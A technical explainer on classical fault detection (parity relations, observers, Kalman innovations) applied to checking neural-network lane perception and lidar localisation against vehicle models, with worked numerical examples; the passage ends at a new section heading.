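# Checking learned perception against vehicle models: analytical redundancy and residuals from classical fault detection

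## Checking a sensor against a model of the vehicle

Control engineers can detect a faulty sensor without installing a second one. They use a model of how the machine moves, together with their other measurements, to predict what the sensor should read. The difference between the actual and predicted readings, called a residual, stays near zero while the model is accurate and nothing is faulty. The method was developed largely on aircraft in the 1970s. Engineers now try it on cameras and lidars whose data pass through a neural network before the rest of the vehicle uses them.

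A car is travelling at 25 m/s (90 km/h) along a straight motorway lane. Twenty times a second, a network uses camera images to estimate the lateral offset e, which is the car's distance from the lane centre in metres, and the heading error ψ, which is the angle between the car and the lane in radians. One second ago both estimates were zero. Since then the estimated offset has grown to half a metre to the left. Over that second the yaw-rate gyro, which measures how fast the car turns about its vertical axis, has read zero, the steering wheel has stayed centred and the speed has not changed.

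These readings are inconsistent. A car that starts parallel to its lane must turn to end up half a metre to one side a second later. If it turned at a constant rate, that rate would be about 0.04 rad/s (a little over two degrees per second), which a working gyro would register.

Either a network error or a curve in the road could explain the disagreement. The network may be following a seam of tar that runs at a slight angle to the painted line. However, if the lane curves to the right with a radius of about 600 m, a car driving straight would also be half a metre to the left after one second. In that case the network, the gyro and the steering sensor are all correct, and the only mistake is the assumption that the road is straight.

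### Duplicate sensors and analytical redundancy

The simpler way to catch a bad sensor is hardware redundancy, which means fitting several sensors of the same kind and comparing them. If two sensors disagree, one is wrong, but the comparison doesn't show which. With three, a majority vote identifies the bad one. In *Reliable Dual-Redundant Sensor Failure Detection and Identification for the NASA F-8 DFBW*, Deckert, Desai and colleagues (1978) studied a NASA jet with digital fly-by-wire controls, meaning that computers sat between the pilot's stick and the control surfaces. They argued that the third sensor does little except vote. It adds almost nothing while all three work, but it adds purchase and maintenance costs. After one sensor fails, comparing the remaining two can reveal a second failure but not which sensor failed.

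So they kept two sensors of each type and took the third vote from the other instruments on board. This approach, called analytical redundancy, uses the relations that a mathematical model imposes between different measured quantities in place of duplicate sensors. For example, rates of turn added up over time have to match the change in the aircraft's attitude, and vertical acceleration has to be consistent with the altimeter readings. Deckert and colleagues worked out four families of such relations, including these two and two more that tied the accelerometers to airspeed and to the aerodynamic forces on the airframe.

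They combined the two kinds of redundancy by comparing the sensors in each pair directly during normal running, and starting the analytic tests only when the two disagreed, to decide which had failed. This made the model's task easier, since the tests only had to distinguish between two sensors. They also ran the analytic tests on a timer, because a direct comparison can miss disturbances that affect both sensors alike, such as heat acting on two sensors in the same part of the aircraft.

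Two cameras facing the same wet road in low sun, each feeding a copy of the same network, can easily produce the same error, whereas a gyro is unaffected by the light. This is probably the strongest reason to check learned perception against a vehicle model.

### The model behind the check

The standard way to write down a vehicle's motion uses three lists of numbers. The state x holds the quantities that summarise where the vehicle is and how it is moving, so that its future depends on them and on whatever acts on it next. The input u holds the known quantities that drive it, such as a steering angle or a measured yaw rate. The output y holds what the sensors report. Time advances in steps, numbered k, and a linear model ties the three together:

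x(k+1) = A x(k) + B u(k)

y(k) = C x(k) + D u(k)

The matrix A describes how the state evolves without input, and B describes how the input affects the state. C, the measurement map, gives the output a sensor should report for each true state. D describes any immediate effect of the input on the sensor reading.

For the car, the state is the pair e and ψ, and the input is the yaw rate ω, counted positive to the left. In one step of 0.05 s the car covers 1.25 m, so for small angles and a straight lane

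e(k+1) = e(k) + 1.25 ψ(k)

ψ(k+1) = ψ(k) + 0.05 ω(k)

The network outputs both states directly, so C is the identity matrix and D is zero. If this model starts at e = 0 and ψ = 0 and receives a yaw rate of zero for twenty steps, it still predicts an offset of zero. The network outputs an offset of 0.5 m, so the residual is 0.5 m.

Whether a 0.5 m residual is large depends on how much the network's estimates scatter when it is working correctly. Suppose the scatter has a standard deviation of 0.05 m in offset and 0.005 rad in heading, independent from frame to frame, and that the gyro is perfect. The uncertainty of 0.005 rad in the starting heading becomes 0.125 m over 25 m of road. Combined with the scatter in the first and last offset estimates, this gives the residual a standard deviation of about 0.14 m, so 0.5 m is about 3.5 standard deviations. Checking each frame against the next would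 detect the drift much less reliably, because the drift averages only 0.025 m per frame while the frame-to-frame residual has a standard deviation of about 0.07 m.

Some parts of a model deserve more trust than others. Chow (1980), in *A Failure Detection System Design Methodology*, illustrates this with two relations between an aircraft's velocity and acceleration. Acceleration is the rate of change of velocity, which is true of any aircraft in any weather. Acceleration also depends on velocity through the aerodynamic forces, but engineers know that function only from experiment, and it can be rather inaccurate. If the aircraft's parameters change, a check built on the first relation still works, but one built on the second may not. Similarly, a car's heading follows from its yaw rate by geometry, but the relation between steering angle and yaw rate depends on the tyres, the load and the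 road surface, which is why the calculation above used the gyro instead of the steering angle.

### Making a residual, then deciding

Chow divides failure detection into two stages. The first, residual generation, processes the raw measurements into a signal in which a failure stands out. The second, decision making, determines from that signal whether to declare a failure. The division also fits hardware redundancy. In a voting system, the residual is the difference between the readings of two like sensors.

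The first stage can use parity relations or observers. Parity relations are equations among present and past measurements and inputs that hold exactly in a fault-free, noise-free model. Observers are algorithms that run the model alongside the vehicle and correct it with the measurements. The second stage can be as simple as a threshold on the latest value or on a moving average, or it can be a sequential statistical test that accumulates evidence until there is enough to decide whether a fault has occurred. Chow notes that, in any design, a system that responds quickly to abrupt changes also responds to noise.

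An uncertain model is better dealt with in the first stage than in the second. Chow and Willsky (1984), in *Analytical redundancy and the design of robust failure detection systems*, argue that a robust detection system comes from a robust first stage. Modelling errors enter at that stage, when the system compares the measurements with the model. In the curved-lane example, the residual already contains the half metre added by the bend, and a threshold high enough to ignore it would also miss the tar seam.

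### Where the method came from

Beard (1971), in *Failure Accommodation in Linear Systems Through Self-Reorganization*, wanted machines that could restructure their own controls after a component failed. To do this, a machine must first locate the failure. Beard's solution was the detection filter, which produces error signals that indicate where the failure is. He proved that a designer can build such a filter for any single failure or change in the observable part of the dynamics.

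Three gyros at right angles can measure any rotation. Beard also argued that a fourth gyro mounted in line with one of them can replace only that one, but a fourth tilted to sense some rotation about all three axes can replace any of them, though this requires more computation.

Potter and Suman wrote about such tilted arrays in 1977, and *Parity Functions as Universal Residual Generators and Tool for Fault Detectability Analysis* (Nyberg, 1997) traces the parity equation and the parity vector to them. With four gyros and three unknown rates of turn, some weighted sum of the four readings, all taken at the same instant, must be zero however the body rotates. If it is not, a gyro is wrong.

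Deckert, Desai and colleagues (1977) outlined the F-8 scheme with paired sensors in *F-8 DFBW sensor failure identification using analytic redundancy*. The fuller report of 1978 describes trials on a real-time simulator and on telemetry from a test flight, into which the engineers had injected failures. They searched only for biases, which are constant errors in a reading, on the grounds that biases seemed likely and that a test for a bias also finds most other failures. They acknowledged that they had no descriptions of how the sensors actually failed. Chow, Lou and colleagues (1984) call the project the first and by far the most successful flight-tested application of its kind in *Redundancy Relations and Robust Failure Detection*, but their praise is not fully independent, because Willsky was an author of both papers.

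Static parity relations can only compare readings taken at the same time. In 1984, Chow and Willsky extended parity relations to dynamic systems, so that one equation can link readings from different times. The check on the drifting car works this way. Each frame is plausible on its own, since a car can be half a metre left of centre, but the current offset is inconsistent with the offset and heading from a second earlier.

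### When the "sensor" is a neural network

Beard assumed that sensors and actuators could fail but that the data processing was completely reliable. When a network interprets camera images, the processing becomes the main suspected source of error. Even with a clean lens, a working chip and software unchanged since its release, the reported offset can be wrong by half a metre.

Road-vehicle safety standards treat these cases separately. ISO 26262, the functional safety standard, covers faults in electrical and electronic systems. FAME's *Fault* (2025), a glossary entry on automated driving, uses that standard's definition of a fault as an abnormal condition, in hardware or software, that can cause a failure. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise without such faults. ISO (2022) gives the inability to perceive the environment correctly as one cause, and notes that this is particularly relevant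 to machine learning. It calls the underlying weakness a functional insufficiency. This is either an insufficiency of specification, where the designers asked for the wrong thing, or a performance insufficiency, where the component does not do what they asked well enough. A particular condition on the road, called a triggering condition, then turns the weakness into a wrong output. For example, a network that follows tar seams in low sun has a performance insufficiency, and its triggering condition is low sun on a road with tar seams.

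The line between faults and functional insufficiencies is partly a convention. ISO concedes that functional insufficiencies could be seen as systematic faults, and justifies the separate standard by saying they need different measures, which is a fair reason. A workshop can replace a cracked camera mount, but replacing the camera won't stop the network from misreading the tar seam. Every other car with the same network is also likely to make the same mistake on the same road in the same light.

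A residual cannot be used to make this distinction, because it is computed only from reported numbers and known inputs. If a bent mount and a confused network each add the same 0.3 m to the same sequence of reports, the two residuals are identical. Control engineers have mostly dealt with this by using broad terms. Chow applies "failure" to any unexpected change that degrades performance, even where nothing has physically failed. Han, Taheri and colleagues (2025) likewise group sensor damage with neural network errors in *A Counterfactual Reasoning Framework for Fault Diagnosis in Robot Perception Systems*. In this broad sense, a fault is any departure from a component's accepted behaviour, including a network's wrong output on intact hardware.

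Engineers know less in advance about how a perception network will fail than about how a conventional sensor will. Chow could describe a sensor fault as a bias, extra noise or a change in the sensor's row of the measurement matrix C. Nobody has a comparable short list for a network, which may be accurate for an hour and then follow a seam in the road instead of the lane marking for two seconds.

### The inference and its four premises

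An engineer who adds such a check wants to conclude that the perception output is wrong when the residual is large and sound when the residual is small. The conclusion that the output is sound requires the first premise below, and the conclusion that it is wrong depends on the other three.

1. **The errors that matter disturb the residual.** Suppose the network had placed the car 0.3 m too far left from the beginning. The first and last reports would carry the same error, the subtraction would cancel it, and the residual would stay near zero while the car drove off-centre.

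2. **Healthy errors have known statistics or bounds.** Half a metre looked large beside 0.14 m, and that figure came from an assumed scatter and an assumed independence between frames. Successive images of a road are nearly the same image, so a network's errors may well persist from one frame to the next.

3. **The perception output is a known function of the vehicle's state.** The matrix C gives one correct reading for each offset and heading. Han and colleagues write the output of a perception system as a function of the state and also of unmeasured conditions around it, such as lighting, weather and moving objects. The same offset can then produce different reports on different days.

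4. **The vehicle model is right.** When any relation fails, Chow concludes that one of the sensors or actuators in it must have failed. That follows only if the relation itself was true, and on the bend with the 600 m radius it was not.

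## Parity relations between measurements over time

A parity relation does not contain the unknown state, so an engineer can evaluate it from sensor readings and known inputs alone. The simplest ones use readings from a single instant and exist whenever there are more independent measurements than unknowns.

### Readings from one instant

Suppose three gyros at right angles read y1, y2 and y3, and a fourth leans equally towards all three axes. The fourth should read the sum of the others divided by √3, so

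r = y4 − (y1 + y2 + y3)/√3

is zero however the body turns. A bias of 0.1 degrees per second in the fourth gyro shifts r by the full 0.1, while the same bias in the first shifts it by only 0.058.

In matrix form, a set of readings y depends on the unknowns x through y = Cx. Multiplying both sides by a row of weights wᵀ gives wᵀy = wᵀCx. If wᵀC = 0, then wᵀy = 0 for every x, and this equation is a parity relation. The weight vectors that satisfy this condition form the left null space of C. With four gyros and three unknown rates, this space has one dimension, so there is one independent parity relation.

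*Optimally Robust Redundancy Relations for Failure Detection in Uncertain Systems* (Lou, Willsky and Verghese, 1985) gives a geometric picture of the same step. Two sensors measure the same variable on different scales, so that y2 = a·y1. On a graph of y2 against y1, every fault-free pair of readings lies on a line through the origin, and the residual y2 − a·y1 is proportional to a pair's distance from that line. Projecting the pair onto the perpendicular discards movement along the line, which could be explained by a change in the true value, and keeps only movement that such a change cannot explain. With a = 2, if the readings drift from 1.0 and 2.0 to 1.5 and 3.0, the residual stays at zero even if both sensors are wrong.

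Some perception outputs can be checked within a single frame because they contain more numbers than there are unknowns. A network that locates the four corners of a runway of known size outputs eight image coordinates, which depend on six unknowns for the camera's position and orientation. The lane network outputs only two numbers for two unknown states, so one frame isn't enough to check them.

Chow calls this form direct redundancy and lists two drawbacks. It needs a lot of hardware, and it can't detect a failed actuator because actuator commands don't appear in the equation.

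### Stacking readings over a window

Comparing readings from different times can provide redundancy that readings from a single instant lack. A speedometer and an accelerometer can't be checked against each other at a single instant, but over a time step T the speed must change by T times the acceleration. Chow also gives a relation for an actuator, in which a simple vehicle's next speed equals a fixed fraction of its present speed, to allow for drag, plus T times the commanded engine force divided by the mass. If the speed sensor is working and the equation doesn't hold, the engine has not delivered the commanded force.

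The general recipe starts from the linear model with the matrices A, B, C and D. Substituting its state equation into its output equation, again and again, expresses each later output in terms of the state at time k:

y(k) = C x(k) + D u(k)

y(k+1) = CA x(k) + CB u(k) + D u(k+1)

y(k+2) = CA² x(k) + CAB u(k) + CB u(k+1) + D u(k+2)

Every extra line adds measurements without adding an unknown, since the model derives all the later states from x(k) and the inputs. This is why waiting can replace a missing sensor. After s further steps, the whole stack is

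Y = O x(k) + H U

Here Y holds the s+1 outputs and U the s+1 inputs. O is the tall matrix with C, CA, and so on down to CA^s as its blocks, and H collects all the terms in B and D. The inputs are known, so subtracting HU leaves O x(k). The last step is to find weights w for which wᵀO = 0. Then

r = wᵀ(Y − HU) = wᵀO x(k) = 0

The state cancels, as it did with the gyros, so the check needs no estimate of it. Lou and colleagues define the parity space of order s as the set of all such weight vectors. Order zero is the static case. Chow describes the order as a memory span, the number of past steps the relation includes.

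Gustafsson and Wahlberg (2005), in *Adaptive Filtering and Change Detection*, show that the minimum number of parity relations from a window of L samples is L times the number of outputs, minus the number of states. Each unmeasured disturbance can reduce this number by up to L. The lane network has two outputs and two states, so one frame gives 2 − 2 = 0 relations and two frames give 4 − 2 = 2.

Even one sensor can supply a parity relation if the window is long enough. By the Cayley–Hamilton theorem, the matrix Aⁿ is a weighted sum of the lower powers of A, where n is the number of states. The row for the latest reading is then a weighted sum of the earlier rows, so a relation of order n or less always exists. Chow points out that such a relation can be used to check a sensor against its own earlier readings, provided that the relation contains no inputs or only trustworthy ones.

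The construction is still in use, and *System representations in subspaces of finite-sample signals* (April 2026) restates it as a finite impulse response filter, so the residual depends only on the latest s+1 samples. Gustafsson's *Residual generation for diagnosis of additive faults in linear systems* derives a formal link between parity space and the Kalman filter.

### Choosing the length of the window

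Nyberg proved that if any linear residual can detect a given fault, a parity relation of order n can too. A window longer than that relation needs does not make any new kinds of fault detectable. He acknowledged that there may be other reasons to use a longer window, and the main one here is noise.

If the errors in the readings are independent, the variance of the residual is the sum of each reading's variance times its squared weight. A longer window can spread the weights so that a persistent error builds up faster than the noise. In Gustafsson and Wahlberg's example of an electric motor with a two-sample window, swapping the speed sensor for a cheaper one with ten times the noise variance raises the chance of mistaking one fault for another from 0.5% to 5%. Their remedy is a longer window, which delays detection.

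A longer window also requires the computer to store more readings and gives errors in the model or the inputs more time to accumulate. Chow works through an example with speed and acceleration. If the residual compares each speed reading with the one before, a constant bias in the speedometer appears for a single step and then cancels. Another version uses the accelerometer alone to carry an early speed reading forward, then compares this prediction with the current reading. A bias that starts after that early reading stays visible, but the accelerometer's noise accumulates in the prediction. Chow recommends this version for short monitoring periods, or with regular restarts.

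The choice of relation matters as much as its length. Eichler, Branlard and Timm (2022), in *Anomaly Detection at the European XFEL using a Parity Space based Method*, tested a parity residual on the superconducting cavities of a particle accelerator. An existing alarm shut down the power when a cavity seemed to have lost its superconductivity, but harmless adjustments and corrupted data also triggered it. The model gives three expressions for the cavity's detuning, the gap between its resonant frequency and the driving frequency, and any two of them should agree. Eichler and colleagues chose the pair that used the fewest uncertain parameters and required no further differentiation of the data, because differentiation amplifies noise. In their experiments, different anomalies produced different patterns in the residual.

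That is good evidence that the method works on real hardware, but the machine had well-understood physics and was sampled at least a million times a second. A lane camera produces perhaps twenty estimates a second, and no physical law describes how its network turns an image into an offset.

### The lane example in full

The model in the opening example assumed a straight road. Bends bring in the lane's curvature κ, which is one divided by the radius, counted positive for a left-hand bend. As the car moves along the lane at speed v, the lane's own direction turns at vκ radians per second. The heading error therefore changes at the difference between the car's yaw rate ω and the lane's turning rate:

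e(k+1) = e(k) + v dt ψ(k)

ψ(k+1) = ψ(k) + dt (ω(k) − v κ(k))

As before, v dt is 1.25 m. Two successive frames give four reported numbers, which depend on two unknowns, the true offset and heading in the first frame. The table shows how each number depends on them after subtracting the known inputs, and lists two sets of weights that cancel the unknowns.

| Reported quantity | Multiple of true e(k) | Multiple of true ψ(k) | Weight in r1 | Weight in r2 |
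|---|---|---|---|---|
| e(k) | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| ψ(k) | 0 | 1 | −1.25 | −1 |
| e(k+1) | 1 | 1.25 | 1 | 0 |
| ψ(k+1) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Multiplying either column of weights by either column of multiples, row by row, and adding up gives zero. Written out, the two relations are

r1 = e(k+1) − e(k) − v dt ψ(k)

r2 = ψ(k+1) − ψ(k) − dt (ω(k) − v κ(k))

The offset relation, r1, requires the car's sideways movement to match its heading error multiplied by the distance travelled. The heading relation, r2, requires the change in heading error to match the difference between the car's turn, as measured by the gyro, and the road's change in direction.

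The heading relation removes the false alarm on the bend, but it needs the curvature as an input. For a right-hand bend of 600 m radius, vκ is about −0.042 rad/s. With the gyro at zero, the model now predicts that the heading error grows by about 0.002 rad per frame, which accounts for the half-metre drift. The offset relation uses neither the gyro reading nor the curvature, so it holds on both straights and bends, but it assumes that the car does not slide sideways.

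Now suppose that the camera mount has twisted slightly, and every reported heading is 0.01 rad (0.6 degrees) too large. In the heading relation, this error cancels as soon as both frames contain it. In the offset relation, it shifts r1 by 1.25 × 0.01 = 0.0125 m in every frame. With the assumed scatter of 0.05 m in offset and 0.005 rad in heading, the standard deviation of r1 is

√(0.05² + 0.05² + (1.25 × 0.005)²) = 0.071 m

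The shift is less than a fifth of the noise, so no sensible threshold on a single r1 would catch it.

Adding up r1 over twenty successive frames works much better. Each offset between the first and the last enters the sum once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and disappears. What remains is

R = e(k+20) − e(k) − 1.25 [ψ(k) + ψ(k+1) + … + ψ(k+19)]

The twisted mount now shifts the residual by 20 × 0.0125 = 0.25 m, twenty times as much as before. The noise comes from only two offsets and twenty small heading terms, so its standard deviation is √(0.05² + 0.05² + 20 × 0.00625²) = 0.076 m, which is 7% more than before.

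| Frames summed | Time | Shift | Noise | Shift divided by noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 s | 0.0125 m | 0.071 m | 0.18 |
| 10 | 0.5 s | 0.125 m | 0.073 m | 1.7 |
| 20 | 1 s | 0.25 m | 0.076 m | 3.3 |
| 40 | 2 s | 0.50 m | 0.081 m | 6.2 |

The two-second window looks best in the table, but the car covers 50 m in that time. An error that began only half a second ago would have produced a shift of 0.125 m in any of the longer windows.

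These numbers are illustrative and assume independent noise. If the network's random heading error stayed constant for the whole second, the twenty heading terms would add up instead of averaging out. The noise in the one-second sum would then be 0.14 m, and a shift of 0.25 m would be only 1.7 standard deviations. The equations also treat the heading as fixed within each frame. When the car turns relative to the lane at 0.04 rad/s, this approximation adds an error of about 0.025 m over a second, which is small compared with the noise.

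A relation that uses the offset alone shows how badly repeated subtraction can go. If the network reported no heading, two states and one output would require a relation of order two:

r = e(k+2) − 2e(k+1) + e(k) − v dt² (ω(k) − v κ(k))

The parity relation's residual has 0.12 m of noise. If the car were turning at 0.04 rad/s while its gyro read zero, the residual would shift by only 0.0025 m. The relation is exact in theory, but at this frame rate it can't detect this fault unless the engineer combines residuals over a much longer window.

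The one-second check in the opening example was another combination. It carried the first reported heading forward with the gyro instead of using all twenty reported headings. This is a worse choice for the twisted mount because the shift is the same 0.25 m but the noise is higher, at 0.14 m.

The gyro-based check works better for the tar seam. Suppose the seam runs 0.02 rad to the right of the lane and the network measures both heading and offset from the seam. The reported heading jumps to 0.02 rad, and the reported offset then grows by 0.025 m per frame. A car that really was pointing 0.02 rad to the left would produce the same reports, so the offset relation, which takes both of its measurements from the network, stays near zero. The gyro-based check still starts from the heading reported before the jump, so its residual reaches half a metre, as in the opening example.

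Even that lasts only while the window includes the jump. Afterwards, the reports in the window all fit a path the car could have taken, so all the relations return to zero. A constant error in offset also cancels from both r1 and r2.

### A camera network that reports offset and heading

In *Robust Offset-Free Lane-Keeping Control Framework for Vision-Only Automated Vehicles*, Lee (2026) uses the same two outputs as the lane example, lateral offset and heading angle. A network processes 40 images a second from a single forward-facing camera. It estimates the heading angle and marks out the lane in the image, and further processing of the marked lane gives the offset and the curvature. The car travels at 20 m/s in TORCS, an open-source driving simulator. Lee uses the model to steer the car and doesn't test for faults, but the same equations would provide parity relations.

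Those relations would differ from r1 and r2 because Lee's model has four states, adding the rates of change of offset and heading, and its input is the steering angle. Two frames give four readings for four unknowns, which leaves no relation, while three frames give two relations. The extra states allow the car to move sideways relative to its heading, which the simpler model does not. But the relations would also contain the car's mass and tyre stiffness, which r2 doesn't need because it uses the gyro.

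A more serious problem is that the curvature in Lee's system comes from the same camera image as the offset and heading. If the network followed a curved seam, it could report a curvature consistent with its wrong heading, and r2 would stay small. A stored map would be a more independent source, but the car would have to know its position on the map. An engineer who trusts neither source can treat the curvature as unknown, which removes r2 and keeps r1.

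Ignoring the curvature is unsafe, at least for steering. Lee (2025), in *Tube-Based Robust Control Strategy for Vision-Guided Autonomous Vehicles*, reports that cars under an earlier controller without a curvature term occasionally left their lane when entering tight turns at high speed.

Lee (2026) also estimated the network's uncertainty at 1.5% on one track and 1.3% on another. Lee added random errors of various sizes to the reported offset and heading, inferred the curvature from the altered values, and compared it with the true curvature. The estimate is the size of added error that gave the highest ratio of added error to resulting curvature error. This method assumes that the network's uncertainty comes from white noise, meaning errors that are independent from frame to frame.

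The added errors were also proportional to the reported values, so they vanish when the car is centred and straight, and the percentages can't replace the 0.05 m and 0.005 rad assumed above. The tracks also had much tighter bends than a motorway. The tightest had radii of about 17 m and 20 m, and taking a 17 m bend at 20 m/s requires a sideways acceleration of more than 2 g, well beyond what ordinary road tyres can provide.

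### A lidar localiser checked against wheel speed and yaw rate

A lidar localiser matches laser scans to a stored map and reports the vehicle's position X, Y and its heading θ in map coordinates. The wheels supply the speed v and the gyro supplies the yaw rate ω. The equivalent relations are

rX = X(k+1) − X(k) − v dt cos θ(k)

rY = Y(k+1) − Y(k) − v dt sin θ(k)

rθ = θ(k+1) − θ(k) − dt ω(k)

The model no longer includes road curvature because map coordinates don't follow the road. The sine and cosine make the model nonlinear, so the null-space method doesn't apply to it directly. That method isn't needed here, because the localiser outputs every state and the engineer can substitute these outputs into the motion equations.

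The first two relations are easier to interpret along and across the vehicle:

r_along = [X(k+1) − X(k)] cos θ(k) + [Y(k+1) − Y(k)] sin θ(k) − v dt

r_across = −[X(k+1) − X(k)] sin θ(k) + [Y(k+1) − Y(k)] cos θ(k)

The along-track relation is most useful where lidar is weakest. In a long tunnel with identical walls, a scan fits the map almost equally well at many points. *FIRE-LIVWO* (2026), which describes a system combining lidar, cameras, radar and wheel sensors, notes that wheel measurements don't depend on external features. If the wheel sensors measure 25 m of travel in a second and the localiser reports 24 m, the summed along-track residual is −1 m, however well each scan fits the map.

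A check on the fit alone could easily miss this error. *Reliable-loc* (2024) found a gap in research on detecting lidar localisation failures. Several of the detectors it reviews classify pairs of laser scans as properly aligned or not, and others examine the probabilities that a localisation algorithm assigns to candidate positions.

The relations above describe the midpoint of the rear axle, but a lidar is usually mounted elsewhere. A lidar 1.5 m ahead of the axle in a car turning at 0.2 rad/s moves sideways at 0.3 m/s even when there is no fault. The wheel equation in *FIRE-LIVWO* includes a term for this motion, the angular velocity multiplied by the displacement between the sensors.

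That equation corrects the position estimate, and other recent systems use wheel data in the same way. *CM-LIUW-Odometry* (2025), designed for coal-mine tunnels, adds wheel measurements when it detects that the lidar can no longer constrain the position estimate along the tunnel axis. *Semantic-LiDAR-Inertial-Wheel Odometry Fusion for Robust Localization in Large-Scale Dynamic Environments* (2025) feeds speed and turning rate from the wheels into the filter that estimates the pose of a 15 m industrial vehicle.

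Once a filter has corrected the position estimate with wheel data, comparing the result with the same wheel data is no longer an independent test. The residual has to use the position from lidar matching alone, before the correction.

The wheel measurements can also be wrong. *Learning Wheel Motion Uncertainty for Degeneracy-Aware LiDAR-Inertial Odometry on Quadrupedal Wheel-Legged Robots*, a paper from October 2026, tests a robot that was made to slip on a plastic sack, dragged by a tether and kicked until its wheels left the ground. Across the four runs, the typical position error was 0.64 m to 1.44 m without lidar and 0.06 m to 0.22 m with it. A parity check between wheels and lidar could have raised an alarm in those runs even though the lidar was working well. A car on a dry road slips far less than the robot did, but on ice or under hard braking, a mismatch leaves the same ambiguity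 about which sensor is wrong.

An autonomous racing system in *Toward the Cognitive--Physical Limits of Embodied Intelligence* (2026) computes residuals by comparing readings from lidar, satellite positioning and velocity sensors with an estimator's predictions. Each residual has a lower and a higher threshold. A lidar residual above the higher threshold triggers an emergency stop only if the satellite residual has also crossed its own. If only the lidar residual is large, the car enters a degraded driving mode.

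## Observers and Kalman filter innovations as residuals

An observer estimates the vehicle's unknown state, whereas a parity relation eliminates it. The observer carries its estimate forward from frame to frame and compares each new measurement with the value predicted from that estimate. The difference is the residual. Many automated vehicles already run an observer, usually a Kalman filter, to steer or to locate themselves, so computing this residual often takes almost no extra computation.

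### One step of a Luenberger observer

The simplest kind, the Luenberger observer, is a copy of the vehicle model with a correction added. Let x̂(k) be its estimate of the state at step k. When the measurement y(k) arrives, the observer first computes the residual:

r(k) = y(k) − C x̂(k)

It then predicts the next state with the model and adds a multiple of the residual:

x̂(k+1) = A x̂(k) + B u(k) + L r(k)

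The designer chooses the gain matrix L. Suppose the car is driving parallel to its lane with an estimated offset of 0.10 m, the network reports 0.20 m, and the gain on the offset is 0.2. The residual is 0.10 m, and the next estimate moves by a fifth of that, to 0.12 m.

Subtracting the observer's equation from the vehicle's shows whether the estimate settles on the truth. Writing ε(k) for the estimation error x(k) − x̂(k), the inputs cancel and leave

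ε(k+1) = (A − LC) ε(k)

If every eigenvalue of A − LC has magnitude less than one, any initial error decays to zero, and so does the residual, which equals Cε(k) here. The designer can place these eigenvalues anywhere by choosing L, as long as the measurements over time determine the state.

A perception error f(k) in the measurement changes both equations:

ε(k+1) = (A − LC) ε(k) − L f(k)

r(k) = C ε(k) + f(k)

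The perception error enters the residual directly through f(k). It also acts through the gain, which moves the estimate towards the wrong measurement and so cancels part of the direct effect. Model errors, such as a wrong curvature, add a further term to the first equation, and only the gain stops their effect from accumulating.

### High gain and low gain

In the lane example, C is the identity matrix. If the gain matrix L has l in both diagonal entries and zeros elsewhere, both eigenvalues of A − LC equal 1 − l. As the car passes the tar seam described earlier, the seam makes the reported heading jump by 0.02 rad and the reported offset drift.

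The table gives the offset residual for three gains. In the last column, the network is healthy but the map's curvature for a 600 m bend is 10% too low.

| Gain l | Largest residual from the seam | Time of the peak | Noise in the residual | Lasting residual from the map error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.025 m | 0.1 s | 0.058 m | 0.001 m |
| 0.2 | 0.051 m | 0.25 s | 0.053 m | 0.007 m |
| 0.05 | 0.19 m | 1 s | 0.053 m | 0.10 m |

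With a gain of 0.5, the estimate follows the seam so quickly that the offset residual never rises above its own noise. The heading residual starts at 0.02 rad, three to four times its noise, but falls back to the noise level after two frames. With a gain of 0.05, the heading residual takes 27 frames to fall back to the noise level, and the offset residual reaches more than three times its noise.

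However, a low gain l also lets the map error build up. The seam's peak grows roughly in proportion to 1/l, while the map error's effect grows roughly in proportion to 1/l². If the model left out the bend entirely, the residual at a gain of 0.05 would settle at about one metre even without a fault. A low gain is only worth using if the model stays accurate for a second or more with little correction from the camera.

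### The Kalman innovation and its covariance

A Kalman filter works out its own gain from two statements about uncertainty. The engineer supplies a covariance matrix Q for the disturbances that the model leaves out and a covariance matrix R for the measurement noise. The filter keeps a third, P, for the error in its prediction. The innovation ν is the measurement minus the prediction of it, and its covariance is

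S = C P Cᵀ + R

The first term is the uncertainty of the prediction, converted into the units of the measurement, and the second is the uncertainty of the measurement. They add because the prediction uses only earlier data, and the filter assumes that the noise in that data is independent of the noise in the new measurement.

The filter then computes the gain K = P Cᵀ S⁻¹ and moves its estimate by Kν. This correction reduces P to (I − KC)P, and predicting the state at the next frame increases P again to A P Aᵀ + Q. Over a whole frame, the filter behaves like a Luenberger observer with gain L = AK.

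Suppose the filter's prediction of the lane offset has a standard deviation of 0.03 m and the network's measurement has one of 0.05 m. The innovation then has a standard deviation of 0.058 m, so an innovation of 0.15 m is 2.6 standard deviations. The Kalman gain is 0.26.

The innovation covariance S gives the expected spread of the innovations, which a plain observer does not provide, and engineers use it to set thresholds in chi-squared tests. But in a linear filter with fixed process and measurement noise covariances Q and R, neither S nor the state error covariance P depends on the measurements. If the network's estimates scatter twice as widely at night, S stays the same, and ordinary night-time errors look like faults.

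S does change when measurements go missing. If the camera drops out, the filter can keep predicting the offset from the gyro, the speed and the map, but uncertainty in heading turns into uncertainty in offset as the car moves. The next table assumes that the heading estimate has a standard deviation of 0.002 rad when the camera stops, and that the gyro, speed and curvature are exact. The last column shows how much a 0.3 m error would stand out in the first report after the camera returns.

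| Time without camera | Uncertainty of predicted offset | Standard deviation of innovation | 0.3 m error, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 0.03 m | 0.058 m | 5.1 |
| 1 s | 0.058 m | 0.077 m | 3.9 |
| 2 s | 0.10 m | 0.12 m | 2.6 |
| 4 s | 0.20 m | 0.21 m | 1.4 |

After four seconds, the innovation from the wrong report would fall within the filter's expected range, and a gain of more than 0.9 would move the estimate almost all the way to that report. Bridging also depends on detecting the camera failure. A blank image is easy to recognise, but if the network keeps reporting plausible offsets from a dazzled camera, the filter would keep using them.

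Many filters therefore reject any measurement whose innovation is too large, a step called gating. Gating protects the estimate from sudden errors, but if the estimate is wrong, it may also reject the measurements that would correct it. It does little against an error that grows slowly. In the example with a gain of 0.26, an innovation of 0.05 m is less than one standard deviation. If the network's error keeps the innovation at that value every frame, and nothing else corrects the offset, the estimate moves by 0.013 m per frame, or 0.26 m in a second.

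The same weakness matters for deliberate attacks. *SoK* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) surveys 121 papers on sensor attacks against autonomous vehicles. It models sensor fusion as a barrier that an injected error passes only if it dominates the fused result. It also records whether an attack works in a single frame or in every frame, and whether its errors exceed those of ordinary faults. An attacker who can control the error precisely in every frame could stay inside the gate and still shift the estimate. A network that drifts along a slowly diverging seam also shifts the estimate while staying inside the gate, even without an attack.

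### Ignoring an unmeasured disturbance

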